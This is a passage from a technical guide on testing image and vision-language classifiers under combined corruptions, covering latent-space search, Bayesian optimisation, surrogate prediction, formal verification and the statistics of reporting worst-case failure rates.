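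Le Coz and colleagues present the method as a way to find corner cases that combine several corruptions. A single number in the generator may well control more than one corruption, especially since blur and noise always appeared together in the training data. But each published corner case comes from changing one number while the rest stay at their average values, and they mention changing several numbers together only as a way to find new corner cases. Some of their images also show a 3 turning into an 8, a 1 or a 5, so the classifier's new answer may be correct.

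Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, reduce that risk by giving the generator the sign type separately. Their conditional variational autoencoder uses 16 numbers to describe everything else about a small photograph of a German traffic sign, such as its brightness, blur and size. The search starts from a random vector near the centre of the latent space and uses PGD to take 20 small steps towards a higher loss. None of the 16 numbers may change by more than 0.5.

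| Traffic-sign classifier | Misclassified images, random vectors | Misclassified images, after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 7.8% | 75.9% |
| Better-performing network | 1.7% | 44.2% |

The ordinary network's results varied widely between signs. It misclassified 99.9 per cent of the "bicycles crossing" images but only 2.6 per cent of the "no entry" images. Speth and colleagues attribute the low figure partly to the "no entry" sign's distinctive colour and shape. As with HyNeA, the figures after the search show how often the search succeeded, not how often the network would fail on the road.

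The search produces thousands of failures, so Speth and colleagues group the latent vectors that lie close together. To test the grouping, they deliberately mislabelled training photographs with bright surroundings, about 10 per cent of the total, and trained a faulty classifier on them. For one type of sign, the method found a group of 385 failures whose central image had a bright background. The original classifier's groups were much further from the planted fault.

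The method's greatest weakness for corner cases is that its generator learns only from existing photographs. If none of them shows a sign in flood water, no latent vector is likely to produce one. Speth and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend using their search alongside tests that experts design. In the traffic-sign example, the search would be suited to finding unexpected lighting and blur in the ordinary scene. The tester should still measure each failure's brightness, contrast and sharpness to find its place in the grid, and have people confirm the sign.

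### Bayesian optimisation

The searches described so far run the classifier on every candidate. Bayesian optimisation first uses a surrogate model, which is fitted to the earlier results and takes little compute, to choose which candidate to run. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. For each untested combination, it gives a predicted failure rate m and a standard deviation s, which is small near combinations that the tester has run and large elsewhere. The tester has to define "near". For blur, low is nearer to nominal than to high, but the six scenes have no order, so the simplest choice is to treat all scenes as equally far apart.

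An acquisition function turns m and s into a single score. A common one is the upper confidence bound:

U = m + k × s

With k = 0, the tester always runs the combination with the highest predicted failure rate. A larger k gives more weight to combinations for which the surrogate's predictions are uncertain. The table uses k = 2 and invented predictions.

| Untested combination | m | s | U | Probability that the failure rate exceeds 10% |
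|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, low contrast, nominal sharpness, lorry | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.34 | Almost 1 |
| Dark, low contrast, blurred, flood water | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Bright, low contrast, blurred, ice road | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The flood combination has the highest U, so the tester runs it next. With k = 0, the tester would have chosen the lorry. A tester who only wanted to know which combinations exceed the 10 per cent limit would have chosen the ice road, because its verdict provides a full bit of information.

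Suppose the classifier misreads 160 of the 400 flood images, a failure rate of 0.40 instead of the predicted 0.25. The surrogate then revises its predictions for related combinations. If a combination's failure rate has correlation ρ with the rate just measured, and the sampling error of the 400 images is small enough to ignore, the update is

m′ = m + ρ × (s/s₀) × (y − m₀)  and  s′ = s × √(1 − ρ²)

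Here y is the measured rate, and m₀ and s₀ are the earlier values for the combination the tester ran. With ρ = 0.5, the ice road's m rises from 0.10 to 0.16 and its s falls from 0.12 to 0.104, so its U rises to 0.37. With ρ = 0.8, the lorry's m rises to 0.304 and its s falls to 0.018, so its U is 0.34. The tester therefore runs the ice road next.

This procedure suits a tester who can stage only 20 or 30 combinations. It needs some initial results, which can come from a small covering array or from a ranking of risky combinations learned on other classifiers. The upper confidence bound is meant to find the single worst combination, so a tester who wants a list of all the bad ones would do better to combine the surrogate with a feature map. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) does this for engineering designs.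 Its program uses MAP-Elites, whose fixed cell boundaries make it easier to choose varied new samples for the surrogate.

### Predicting corners from simpler tests

TestifAI, a tool that Arif and colleagues presented at a software engineering conference in 2026, runs every test with one or two changes and uses a surrogate to predict the results of all tests with three or more. Their five tasks include one with German traffic signs altered by darkening, video transmission errors and blur.

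Each change has a severity from 0 (absent) to 5. With three changes there are 6³ = 216 tests: one on the unaltered images, 15 with one change, 75 with two and 125 with three. A test's result is the share of images that the classifier gets right. TestifAI runs the 91 tests with at most two changes and predicts the results of the other 125. With four changes, it would run 171 of 1,296 tests.

If the changes acted independently, the classifier's accuracy on a combination could be predicted by multiplying its accuracies on the individual changes. For example, if the classifier has an accuracy of 0.9 after one change and 0.8 after another, the prediction for both together is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Adding a third change with an accuracy of 0.7 lowers the prediction to 0.504.

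Arif and colleagues propose a chi-squared test to check whether the rule holds. For each combination, the tester compares the measured share r̂ with the predicted share r on N images, then adds up the results:

χ² = Σ (r̂ − r)² / [r(1 − r)/N]

If the predicted accuracy is 0.72 and the classifier is right on 710 of 1,000 images, that combination adds 0.5, which is well within chance. If it is right on only 650, the combination adds 24.3, so the two changes interact. A single comparison would exceed 3.84 by chance only 5 per cent of the time.

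The number of images the test needs for its normal approximation to work depends on r. It needs 24 images when r = 0.72 but more than 891 when r = 0.99, so the 400 images per combination in the running example would be too few for a mild condition that the classifier nearly always handles.

The product rule also assumes that the classifier is almost perfect on unaltered images. One of the detectors that Arif and colleagues tested was only 82.2 per cent accurate. If two changes did no harm at all, each would give 0.822 by itself, and the rule would predict 0.676 for the pair instead of 0.822. Dividing the product by the accuracy on unaltered images, r₀, corrects this:

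r₁₂ = r₁ × r₂ / r₀

A tester who skips the correction may report an interaction where there is none.

For changes that do interact, TestifAI uses a random forest, which averages the predictions of 100 decision trees. Each tree sorts tests by a series of conditions, such as whether the blur is above 2, and predicts the share of correct answers among the training results that meet the same conditions. TestifAI trains the forest on individual images, each recorded with the severity of every change and whether the classifier was right. The user can then ask for the average accuracy over any region, such as all tests with blur above 2 and brightness at 5.

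TestifAI has an aggregate error below 7 per cent and runs the classifier 60 to 80 per cent fewer times. Most of the saving comes from leaving out the 125 three-change tests, which are 58 per cent of the total. TestifAI also processes images in batches of 100 and stops a test early once successive results barely differ. This raised the saving to 61.6 to 83 per cent on four of the five tasks and made no difference on the fifth.

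The error was larger in the region where all three severities are 3 or more, which is where an auditor would most want accuracy. The estimated average over the 27 tests there was off by up to 0.109. The forest was trained on none of those tests, compared with 19 of the 27 in the mildest region. Errors on individual tests can be larger than the error in the average, because errors in opposite directions cancel out when averaged.

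It is unclear whether an error of 0.109 means that TestifAI overestimates or underestimates the classifier's accuracy. Arif and colleagues define the error as the predicted share minus the true share, so a positive error should mean that the prediction is too high. But they also describe positive errors as pessimistic, which would mean that the prediction is too low. If TestifAI predicts an accuracy of 0.70 in the severe region, the true figure could therefore be about 0.59 or about 0.81.

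The forest may overestimate accuracy when three severe changes are combined, because each decision tree can only average results from its training data. If the lowest accuracy in the one- and two-change tests is 0.55, the forest can't predict anything below 0.55, even if the true accuracy with three severe changes is 0.30.

In another, harmless inconsistency, the paper's text gives 90 tests for training and 126 held out, but its own counts add up to 91 and 125. The difference is probably the test on unaltered images.

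Two other details make the published accuracy somewhat flattering. Arif and colleagues report that over 90 per cent of the errors on all 216 tests were within 0.1, but this includes the 91 tests the forest had learned from. If the remaining errors all fell on the 125 predicted tests, up to 17 per cent of the predictions could have missed by more than 0.1. Arif and colleagues also chose the forest's settings by comparing its predictions with real three-change results. A user who wants to avoid running those tests wouldn't have these results.

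In the running example, the same approach would mean testing the 54 combinations with at most two extreme or rare factors and predicting the other 108, including all 40 corner cases that matter most. An auditor shouldn't accept predictions for those 40. A better plan is to add the 42 two-factor combinations to the 52-row plan, for a total of 94 combinations and 37,600 images, or 58 per cent of the full design. The tester can then predict the 40 corners from the simpler tests and compare the predictions with the measured results. A logistic regression with terms for single factors and pairs would suit this better than a forest, because the regression can predict results lower than any in the training data. A corner with a much worse result than predicted probably involves an interaction of three or more factors.

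### How adaptive selection goes wrong

A classifier can do well on every single change and every pair of changes but fail when three are combined. Suppose people and classifiers can still read a sign after any two of darkening, contrast loss and blur, but not after all three. The classifier might be right on 98 per cent of images after each change and 96 per cent after each pair. These figures fit the product rule almost exactly, and the rule predicts 94 per cent for all three. If the true figure is 30 per cent, the simpler tests contain no evidence of the drop for a surrogate to learn from. Arif and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and found that adding a modest number of three-change tests improved the predictions. The minivans that classifiers mistook for snowplows are a real example of a failure that depended on at least three conditions.

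An adaptive plan should reserve some of its tests for combinations where the surrogate predicts a low failure rate. If it tests only combinations with high predicted rates, nobody will find out when a low prediction is wrong.

**Generator faults that look like failures.** A search for wrong answers will also find wrongly drawn signs. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 images, of which 20 show the wrong digit and 10 are valid images that the classifier misreads. In a random sample, about 2 per cent of the images would show the wrong digit. If the classifier reads those wrong digits correctly, they make up two thirds of the images counted as misclassified. An evolutionary search would then make new versions of those 20 images, and their share could grow with every round.

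If people check the images only at the end, the tests run on invalid images have already been wasted. It is better to check a small batch after each round and remove invalid images before the search builds on them. Limiting the total change to each image also helps keep it valid.

A search may find 500 failures that all come from one photograph of a lorry with a confusing number plate. They show one weakness, and repairing it might remove all 500. A feature map reduces the problem by keeping only one image per cell, but neighbouring cells can still contain versions of the same photograph. The tester should therefore record the base image of every failure and count the different base images that fail in each combination.

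The worst score in a search is usually partly luck, so after the search the tester should make new images of the worst-scoring combinations, using base photographs that the search did not use. If the classifier misreads the sign on 20 different lorries, the combination is causing the failure, but if it fails only on the original lorry, the more likely cause is that lorry's number plate.

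## What a passed test suite leaves untested

Suppose the classifier correctly reads a sign in flood water at all eight corners of the brightness-contrast-sharpness box. It may still misread the sign in milder conditions, unless increasing the severity never makes the sign easier to read. This assumption is known as monotonicity.

Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the distances of brightness, contrast and sharpness from nominal, each from 0 (nominal) to 1 (extreme). Take two versions of one picture, s and t, with every feature changed in the same direction. The assumption is:

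if s₁ ≤ t₁, s₂ ≤ t₂ and s₃ ≤ t₃, and the classifier is wrong at s, then it is also wrong at t

A correct answer at a corner would then guarantee correct answers at all milder settings in the same directions. Every setting in the box lies between nominal and one of the eight corners, so passing at all eight would guarantee correct answers throughout the box.

The assumption has to hold for each picture, not just on average. Suppose the classifier misreads 5 of 100 signs at half severity and 20 at full severity. Accuracy falls as expected, but if the classifier reads 3 of the original 5 correctly at full severity, a test at full severity misses those 3 failures. Running all 162 combinations doesn't solve this, because the grid has no settings between nominal and extreme.

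### Why a milder image can be harder

A higher severity label may not mean a more severe corruption. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) converts the five fog levels of ImageNet-C into equivalent visibility in real fog. Median visibility falls from 110 metres at level 1 to 55 metres at level 5, but visibility falls steadily from level to level in only 52 per cent of the images. Levels 3 and 4 use the same fog strength and differ only in the roughness of the pattern.

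Even with correct labels, two image changes can partly cancel. For example, higher brightness can offset the darkening from a contrast multiplier. An image with both changes at full strength may then look more ordinary than one with milder changes.

The choice of severity measure also affects the results. Le Coz and colleagues measured corruption as a distance in their generator's latent space. Accuracy fell steadily with distance when they used about 100 dimensions, but not when they used most or all of them.

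Stronger corruption can also improve an answer by accident. According to *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025), it moved some wrong answers towards the correct one while doing more damage to answers that had been right. This breaks the assumption that stronger corruption only makes answers worse, but it matters less to a tester who has already excluded pictures that the classifier gets wrong without corruption.

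Even when the assumption holds, corner tests don't show where failures begin. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a drone detector's score fell from 0.492 in clear air to 0.114 in the thickest uniform fog. The steepest losses came in the lighter fog, which tests in clear air and thick fog alone would not have revealed.

### M³-Test

In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how many failures remain after a model passes a limited set of tests. They gave four vision-language models 1,500 questions about images. They changed each image in five ways (blur, noise, JPEG compression, brightness and contrast) and the text of each question in five ways (typing errors, neighbouring-key errors, confusions between similar characters, spacing and punctuation, and capitalisation). They applied each change at four strengths.

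Each question had one unaltered version, 20 with only the image changed, 20 with only the text changed, and 20 × 20 = 400 with both changed. Running all 441 versions of 1,500 questions on four models produced about 2.6 million responses.

In one example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when either the image was slightly blurred or the question contained a few confused characters. With both changes, it answered "Brown". It had passed all 40 single-change tests and all 25 joint tests at maximum strength, but it failed four milder combinations of blur and confused characters.

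Wan and Wang kept the questions that a model answered correctly in the unaltered version and in all 40 single-change tests. They counted such a question as affected if the model failed at least one of its 400 joint tests. They then used two measures to judge any smaller suite of joint tests:

discovery = affected questions that fail at least one test in the suite / all affected questions

residual failure = affected questions that pass the whole suite / all questions that pass the whole suite

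For Qwen2.5-VL, 155 of the 540 questions that passed the single-change tests were affected. The 25 maximum-strength tests caught 92 of the 155, a discovery rate of 59 per cent. The other 63 were among the 448 questions that passed the suite, a residual failure rate of 14.1 per cent.

| Model | Passed all single-change tests | Affected | Discovery, 25 corners | Residual failure, 25 corners | Residual failure, 100 equal-strength tests |
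|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 89 (61%) | 54% | 42.3% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 550 | 117 (21%) | 64% | 8.8% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 155 (29%) | 59% | 14.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 170 (26%) | 63% | 11.4% | 7.0% |

An average over all the tests would have hidden the problem, because the two Qwen models failed fewer than 0.6 per cent of the joint tests on these questions. Even on an affected question, they failed only about seven of the 400 tests on average. Many of the missed failures were close to a corner. For Qwen2.5-VL, keeping the image change at full strength and reducing the text change by one level exposed failures on more than half of the affected questions that the corner tests had missed.

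Wan and Wang also compared ways to choose 25 joint tests for each question. One, a risk order, ranks the 400 combinations by how often other models failed them on other images.

| Order of testing | Discovery, Qwen2.5-VL | Discovery, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering arrays, average of 64 | 53% | 57% |
| Maximum strength first | 65% | 68% |
| Risk order from the other three models | 80% | 80% |

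Maximum-first did slightly better here than the 25 corners in the first table because this comparison skipped duplicate inputs and used the spare tests on more combinations. It also beat the best of the 64 pairwise arrays for every model. With only ten tests per question, the risk order found about 70 per cent of the affected Qwen questions, while maximum-first found about 30 per cent.

Learning the risk order from scratch took between 327,000 and 420,000 model runs, compared with 10,000 to 13,000 for screening a new model on about 300 questions. Using the risk order therefore makes sense mainly for developers who already have complete results from earlier models.

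### Were the failures real?

With 400 joint tests per question, a random error rate of 0.1 per cent would make about a third of the questions fail at least once. Wan and Wang therefore reran all 2,209 joint failures of the two Qwen models. About 90 per cent failed again, which would be very unlikely if the original failures had been random. They also reran an equal number of passed tests from the same questions, and 0.3 to 0.6 per cent of those failed. They didn't rerun the questions that had passed every test, so the number of affected questions could be higher than reported.

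Grading may also have introduced errors, because a small Qwen model graded every answer that didn't exactly match a reference. Wan and Wang reviewed 71 failures from questions that had failed only one joint test, where a single grading mistake would change the verdict. They kept 63 as failures under the original labels, and 57 after resolving disputes over synonyms, references and format. Qwen2.5-VL had 37 questions that failed only one joint test. Removing a fifth of them, roughly the proportion overturned in the review, would lower its share of affected questions only from 29 to about 27 per cent.

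The results are weaker evidence against monotonicity than they appear, because each strength level was a separate version. A stronger typing error could fall on a different word, and an image brighter at level 3 could be darker at level 4. A failure at level 3 and a pass at level 4 may therefore come from two different changes rather than one change becoming less harmful.

Each combination in the experiment paired an image change with a text change, so the experiment never tested two image changes together, such as darkness and blur. Pure image classifiers, such as those for traffic signs, receive no text, so applying these percentages to them is an inference.

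### Evidence from image classifiers

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested the assumption more directly in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. They rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10 per cent of their width and height. Combining 31 angles with 25 positions gave 775 versions of each image. The table gives the results for a standard ImageNet classifier.

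| Versions tried per image | Images classified correctly in every version tried |
|---|---|
| The original only | 76.0% |
| One random version | 63.4% |
| Ten random versions | 47.8% |
| All 775 versions | 31.4% |

Ten random versions caused about 63 per cent of the total drop in accuracy. Most images failed at only a few of the 775 settings, and the failing angles did not form one continuous range. A classifier might be right at 10 degrees, wrong at 14 and right again at 20, so a pass at 30 degrees would not rule out failures at smaller angles.

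Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, found similar pockets when they moved a virtual camera around 3D objects. A small turn cut one network's score for "teapot" from 100 per cent to almost zero. They call these sharp failures "traps" when they occur inside a range of viewpoints that the network otherwise handles well. InceptionV3, which had the clearest traps, was more accurate than ResNet50 on ordinary images but less robust to changes of viewpoint.

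These experiments show that pockets of failure exist, but not how common they are in current classifiers under darkness, low contrast and blur. The networks tested are old, and viewpoints have no natural order of severity. In *MAPS* (2026), which renders each object in 5,000 settings chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, newer transformer networks generally kept higher accuracy than older convolutional ones. Lighting also affected the networks less than camera roll and elevation did. An auditor should therefore expect pockets of failure but measure how common they are in the classifier under test.

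A very fine grid of rotations and shifts may not be necessary. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that a grid of 7,500 lowered accuracy only slightly more than a coarser one did.

### Proving a whole range

A test checks one setting, but formal verification can cover every setting in a range. The tester describes the range mathematically, and a program called a verifier searches it for an image that the network misclassifies. The verifier finds a counterexample, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

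In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) studied a prototype network from Airbus that sorts small greyscale images into aircraft, vehicles, people and "no object". The network classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, and the researchers tried to prove that small changes to those 1,145 images would not alter its answers.

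One extra input, b, represents the change in brightness, and the network adds it to every pixel. The verifier can then let b take any value between −β and β. For noise, each pixel can vary independently by up to ε. Both changes are added to the pixel values, so the verifier can handle them together.

Contrast is harder to verify because it multiplies the pixels. If the photograph is fixed, multiplying it by an unknown contrast factor is linear. If noise also makes the pixels unknown, the verifier has to multiply two unknowns, which verifiers of this kind usually can't do. Elboher and colleagues therefore checked contrast separately. They left simultaneous changes in brightness and contrast for future work and did not test blur.

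The table gives some of the results, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. The analysis of brightness and noise ran out of time on 48 images, which leaves 1,097.

| Range of changes | Images | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness up to 0.5 either way | 1,097 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Noise up to 0.05 | 1,097 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise up to 0.05 and brightness up to 0.1 | 1,097 | 194 | 371 | 532 |
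| Noise up to 0.1 | 1,097 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| Contrast factor from 0.5 to 1.5 | 1,145 | 839 | 306 | 0 |

A proof shows that, for 958 images, no brightness shift of up to half the scale changes the classifier's answer, which no finite number of tests could establish. But the proof's formula for brightness has no clipping step, so it doesn't cover a real photograph in which part of the sign has turned pure white.

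Elboher and colleagues also use the word "monotonicity", but for a logical relation between ranges. The range up to 0.5 contains the range up to 0.3, so a proof for the larger range also covers the smaller one, and a counterexample in the smaller range also lies in the larger one. This let them skip about 60 per cent of the verifier runs. The relation holds even if the classifier fails in isolated parts of a range, but passing a test at exactly 0.5 does not guarantee passing at 0.3.

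The work is slow even for a small network. The images were 32 pixels wide and the network had about 8,000 neurons, but the researchers had to allow up to 6.25 hours for each query and 80 hours for each image. Image classifiers in common use have millions of parameters.

### Certificates in a latent space

In *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021), Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues tried to prove robustness to changes with no simple pixel formula, such as the angle of a face or the clouds in a sky. In their method, AuditAI, the classifier and an image generator share an encoder, and some numbers in the encoder's latent vectors correspond to recognisable properties. AuditAI lets one property vary within ± ε and calculates bounds on the classifier's scores over that range.

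AuditAI checks a whole range of changes by passing intervals through the network instead of single numbers. If a neuron computes 2u − v, and u and v each lie between 0 and 1, its output lies between −1 and 2. AuditAI repeats this calculation for every layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no change in the range can alter the answer.

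The intervals may be wider than necessary. If u and v were always equal, the true range in this example would be 0 to 1. The method can therefore fail to certify an image that the classifier would always get right, so the share of images without a certificate, called the "verified error", is an upper limit on the share that the classifier can get wrong.

One task was to decide whether a picture of a tower showed vegetation. The verified error was 1 per cent when scene brightness could vary by 0.5 in the latent space, 18 per cent when it could vary by 1.0, and 49 per cent when it could vary by 2.0. The published tower tests varied either brightness or cloud, not both.

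The proof starts from the latent vector, so it doesn't cover encoder errors. Bharadhwaj and colleagues checked this by changing the brightness of the pixels directly. Of 1,000 certified images, 96 failed the check for a range of 0.5 and 85 for 1.5. They see this as evidence that the certificates are robust, but an auditor could hardly treat a certificate as a guarantee if it may not hold for nearly one image in ten. However, their check relied on bounds, so the certificate may hold for some of the failed images even though the check couldn't prove it.

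AuditAI requires a good generator and a classifier trained with the shared encoder, so an auditor can't apply it directly to another company's finished classifier. The range must also stay small enough for the generator to produce realistic images. For chest X-rays, people could not distinguish generated images from real ones at ranges up to 1.0, but they identified the generated ones more than 70 per cent of the time at 4.0 and above.

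Neither method covers an open-ended set of scenes. The runway proofs apply only to small changes around particular photographs. They can't cover a dry roadside becoming flooded, because no formula describes that change. AuditAI can test only variations that its generator has learned, close to images that someone has already encoded. An auditor can use proofs for a small network and simple changes, but still has to choose and produce the scenes.

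A compromise is to use a statistical test, as in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), to decide whether the failing share of a range is below a chosen limit. For example, 300 random settings without a failure give about 95 per cent confidence that less than 1 per cent of the range fails. The guarantee is weaker than a full proof because a small pocket of failures can remain, but the method works for larger networks.

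### Splitting the budget

A sensible default is to use equal numbers of images for corners and interior points, make the single-factor controls from the same signs, and reserve about a tenth of all images for follow-up. The M³-Test comparison suggests that corners are the best first choice when nothing is known about the classifier. Interior points test the monotonicity assumption, and failures there may matter more because milder conditions are usually more common on the road.

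Suppose the auditor can use at most 20,800 images, the size of the earlier 52-row plan. Pasting 200 signs into each of the six scenes gives 1,200 base pictures, 1,000 of which show unlikely scenes.

| Part of the test | How the auditor makes it | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Corners | All 8 corners for each of the 1,000 pictures of unlikely scenes | 8,000 |
| Interior, near corners | 4 settings per picture, each with two features extreme and the third halfway back to nominal | 4,000 |
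| Interior, random | 4 settings per picture, drawn from the whole box | 4,000 |
| Controls | 200 signs in the all-nominal ordinary case and the 11 edge cases | 2,400 |
| Follow-up | New pictures and settings around the failures | 2,400 |
| Total | | 20,800 |

This plan gives each corner 200 images instead of 400, so the estimate of its failure rate is less precise, but the auditor can follow each sign from the controls to the corners and the interior. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 pictures pass their controls and all eight corners, and 35 of those fail at an interior setting. The residual failure is at least 5 per cent, and a pass at the corners is not good evidence that the classifier will pass in milder conditions. The auditor should use the follow-up images to find out how far each pocket of failures extends and whether it appears with new base pictures.

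Testing eight interior settings is not enough to show that any one picture is free of failures. If a picture fails in 7 of every 400 settings, like the average affected question in M³-Test, testing four random settings has only a 7 per cent chance of finding a failure. Across 100 such pictures, though, the auditor would expect to find failures in about seven, enough to show that the problem exists.

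The interior settings also need to be strong enough to produce a visible change, especially if the scene itself varies. An interior image meant to show snow is just another ordinary image if no snow is visible. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), people could clearly see the intended change, such as snow, in only 24 per cent of images at a strength of 1.0, compared with 84 per cent at 2.5.

The split should change when the auditor has better information. If a proof covers brightness for a photograph, the auditor doesn't need to test that photograph at random brightness settings. If the developer has complete results from earlier versions of the classifier, the auditor can move some of the random interior images to settings where those versions often failed.

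## Estimating and reporting worst-case behaviour

After the test, the auditor has a failure rate for every combination and must decide which figure to report first. The main candidates are the rate on the worst tested combination, the average over the corners, and the rate weighted by how often each combination occurs in use:

worst = max r_c

average = (1/K) Σ r_c

weighted = Σ w_c r_c

Here r_c is the failure rate on combination c, and K is the number of corners. The weight w_c is the share of all signs encountered in use that fall under combination c, so the weighted sum also includes ordinary conditions. The table compares two invented classifiers on three corners.

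| | Share of signs in use | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything outside the three corners | 99% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Dark, low contrast, blurred, lorry | 0.9% | 2% | 14% |
| Dark, high contrast, sharp, ice road | 0.09% | 4% | 14% |
| Bright, low contrast, blurred, flood water | 0.01% | 30% | 14% |
| Worst tested combination | | 30% | 14% |
| Average over the corners | | 12% | 14% |
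| Weighted rate | | 0.52% | 0.44% |

Classifier A has the better average over the corners, but B does better on the other two measures. B's lower weighted rate comes entirely from ordinary conditions. If the auditor applies the weights only within the corners, A fails on 2.5 per cent of signs and B on 14 per cent. A weighted rate therefore means little unless the auditor states which conditions it covers.

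The worst rate depends on how finely the tester divides the conditions. Classifier A might misread 30 per cent of signs in the flood corner because it misreads nearly every 80 sign and hardly any others. Dividing the corner by sign type would then raise the worst rate to nearly 100 per cent without any change in the classifier. The tester should therefore fix the combinations before seeing the results.

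A corner-case audit should report the worst tested combination first, with its name and uncertainty, because the average and the weighted rate can hide it. The audit should also report those two figures alongside it.

### No failures in 300 images

If a classifier has a true failure rate of p, the chance that it classifies n independent images without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 per cent and n = 300, that chance is 4.9 per cent. An auditor who sees no failures in 300 images can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. The exact upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which the 3/n rule approximates.

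A few failures raise the limit quickly:

| Images | Upper limit after no failures | After one failure | After three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 14.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 400 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% |

These limits apply only to images like those in the test. For example, a limit estimated from pasted, darkened signs doesn't cover real night photographs, which may be harder to classify.

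### Why the worst corner looks too bad

Suppose all 40 corners have a true failure rate of 10 per cent, and the tester runs 50 images of each. Each corner will average five failures, but the counts will vary by chance. The worst corner will have about ten failures on average, an apparent rate of 20 per cent, and the best will usually have one or none. A reader could easily mistake this variation for real differences in the classifier's weaknesses, although every corner is equally hard.

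More images reduce the exaggeration but don't remove it. With 200 images per corner, the worst corner would still show about 15 per cent, and with 400 about 13 per cent.

The remedy, as after an adaptive search, is to test the worst corners again on images made from new base pictures. The auditor should report only the second result. If the classifier misreads 44 of 400 new images at one corner, the estimate is 11 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 8 to 14 per cent. Adding the original 10 failures in 50 images would bias the estimate upward, to 12 per cent, because the tester chose that corner for its bad result.

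Retesting only the corner with the most failures in the first round is risky, because a corner with a higher true failure rate may have had fewer failures by chance. Suppose one corner has a true failure rate of 25 per cent and the other 39 have 10 per cent. The bad corner has about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least 8 failures in 50 images. On average, about five of the others will also reach 8. Retesting every corner with 8 or more failures would therefore usually include the bad one and require about six retests. At 400 images each, these would use the 2,400 follow-up images in the earlier budget.

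Fresh images also help developers avoid crediting a repair that had no effect. A developer who retrains the classifier on the worst corner and then sees that corner's failure rate fall from 20 to 10 per cent may think the retraining worked. In the example with equal corners, the rate would have fallen by that much without any retraining. Running the old and new versions on the same fresh images would show whether the retraining helped.

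### Correcting for many comparisons

Suppose an auditor tests 40 corners to identify those with failure rates above 10 per cent, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If all 40 failure rates are exactly 10 per cent and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 per cent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of error by the number of comparisons, here 0.05/40 = 0.00125. A corner with a true failure rate of 10 per cent would produce ten or more failures in 50 images with a probability of about 0.025. That is below the 0.05 threshold for a single corner but well above the corrected threshold, which requires at least 13 failures.

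Holm's method is slightly less strict than the Bonferroni correction and gives the same protection against false alarms. For 40 corners, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/40, the second with 0.05/39 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. If the auditor only wants to choose corners to retest on fresh images, the Benjamini–Hochberg method is strict enough. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged corners, and the retest can then settle each case.

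We can claim that every corner's failure rate is below a limit without correcting for multiple tests, provided that each corner passes its own test at the 5 per cent level. If any corner's true rate is above the limit, that corner has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. For the same reason, the highest of the 40 separate upper limits is a valid 95 per cent limit on the worst true rate, although it is loose, at about 32 per cent with ten failures in 50 images.

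### Variants of one picture

The calculation for 300 images assumes that each result is independent. Ten versions of the same photograph share a sign, an angle and a background, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If the tester makes m versions of each base picture and the results for two versions have correlation ρ, then N images carry roughly as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 30 base pictures, ten versions of each and ρ = 0.5, the 300 images count as about 55. A run without failures then bounds the failure rate at about 5 per cent instead of 1. If the versions always succeed or fail together, the 300 images count as 30, and the limit is 9.5 per cent.

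A run without failures provides no data for estimating ρ, so it is safest to count base pictures. Backgrounds also matter, because if the tester pastes 200 different signs into only four photographs of floods, the results may depend mostly on those four photographs.

When the data contain failures, a bootstrap can account for test images that share a base picture. The auditor draws base pictures at random with replacement, takes all versions of each one drawn, and calculates the failure rate. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the rates form the 95 per cent confidence interval. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) resamples test questions the same way, keeping each question with its altered versions.

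An interval that ignores the shared pictures is too narrow for an average over many versions, because it treats versions of the same picture as separate evidence. For the difference between a corner and its control, the interval is usually too wide, because it loses the precision gained by comparing each sign with itself.

### Weighting by how often conditions occur

An unweighted accuracy depends on the mix of images the tester chose. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its developer has promised 90 per cent accuracy in Germany. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94 per cent, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 per cent. With the German ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7 per cent. Both testers could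 have reached that figure by reweighting their results to match the German ratio.

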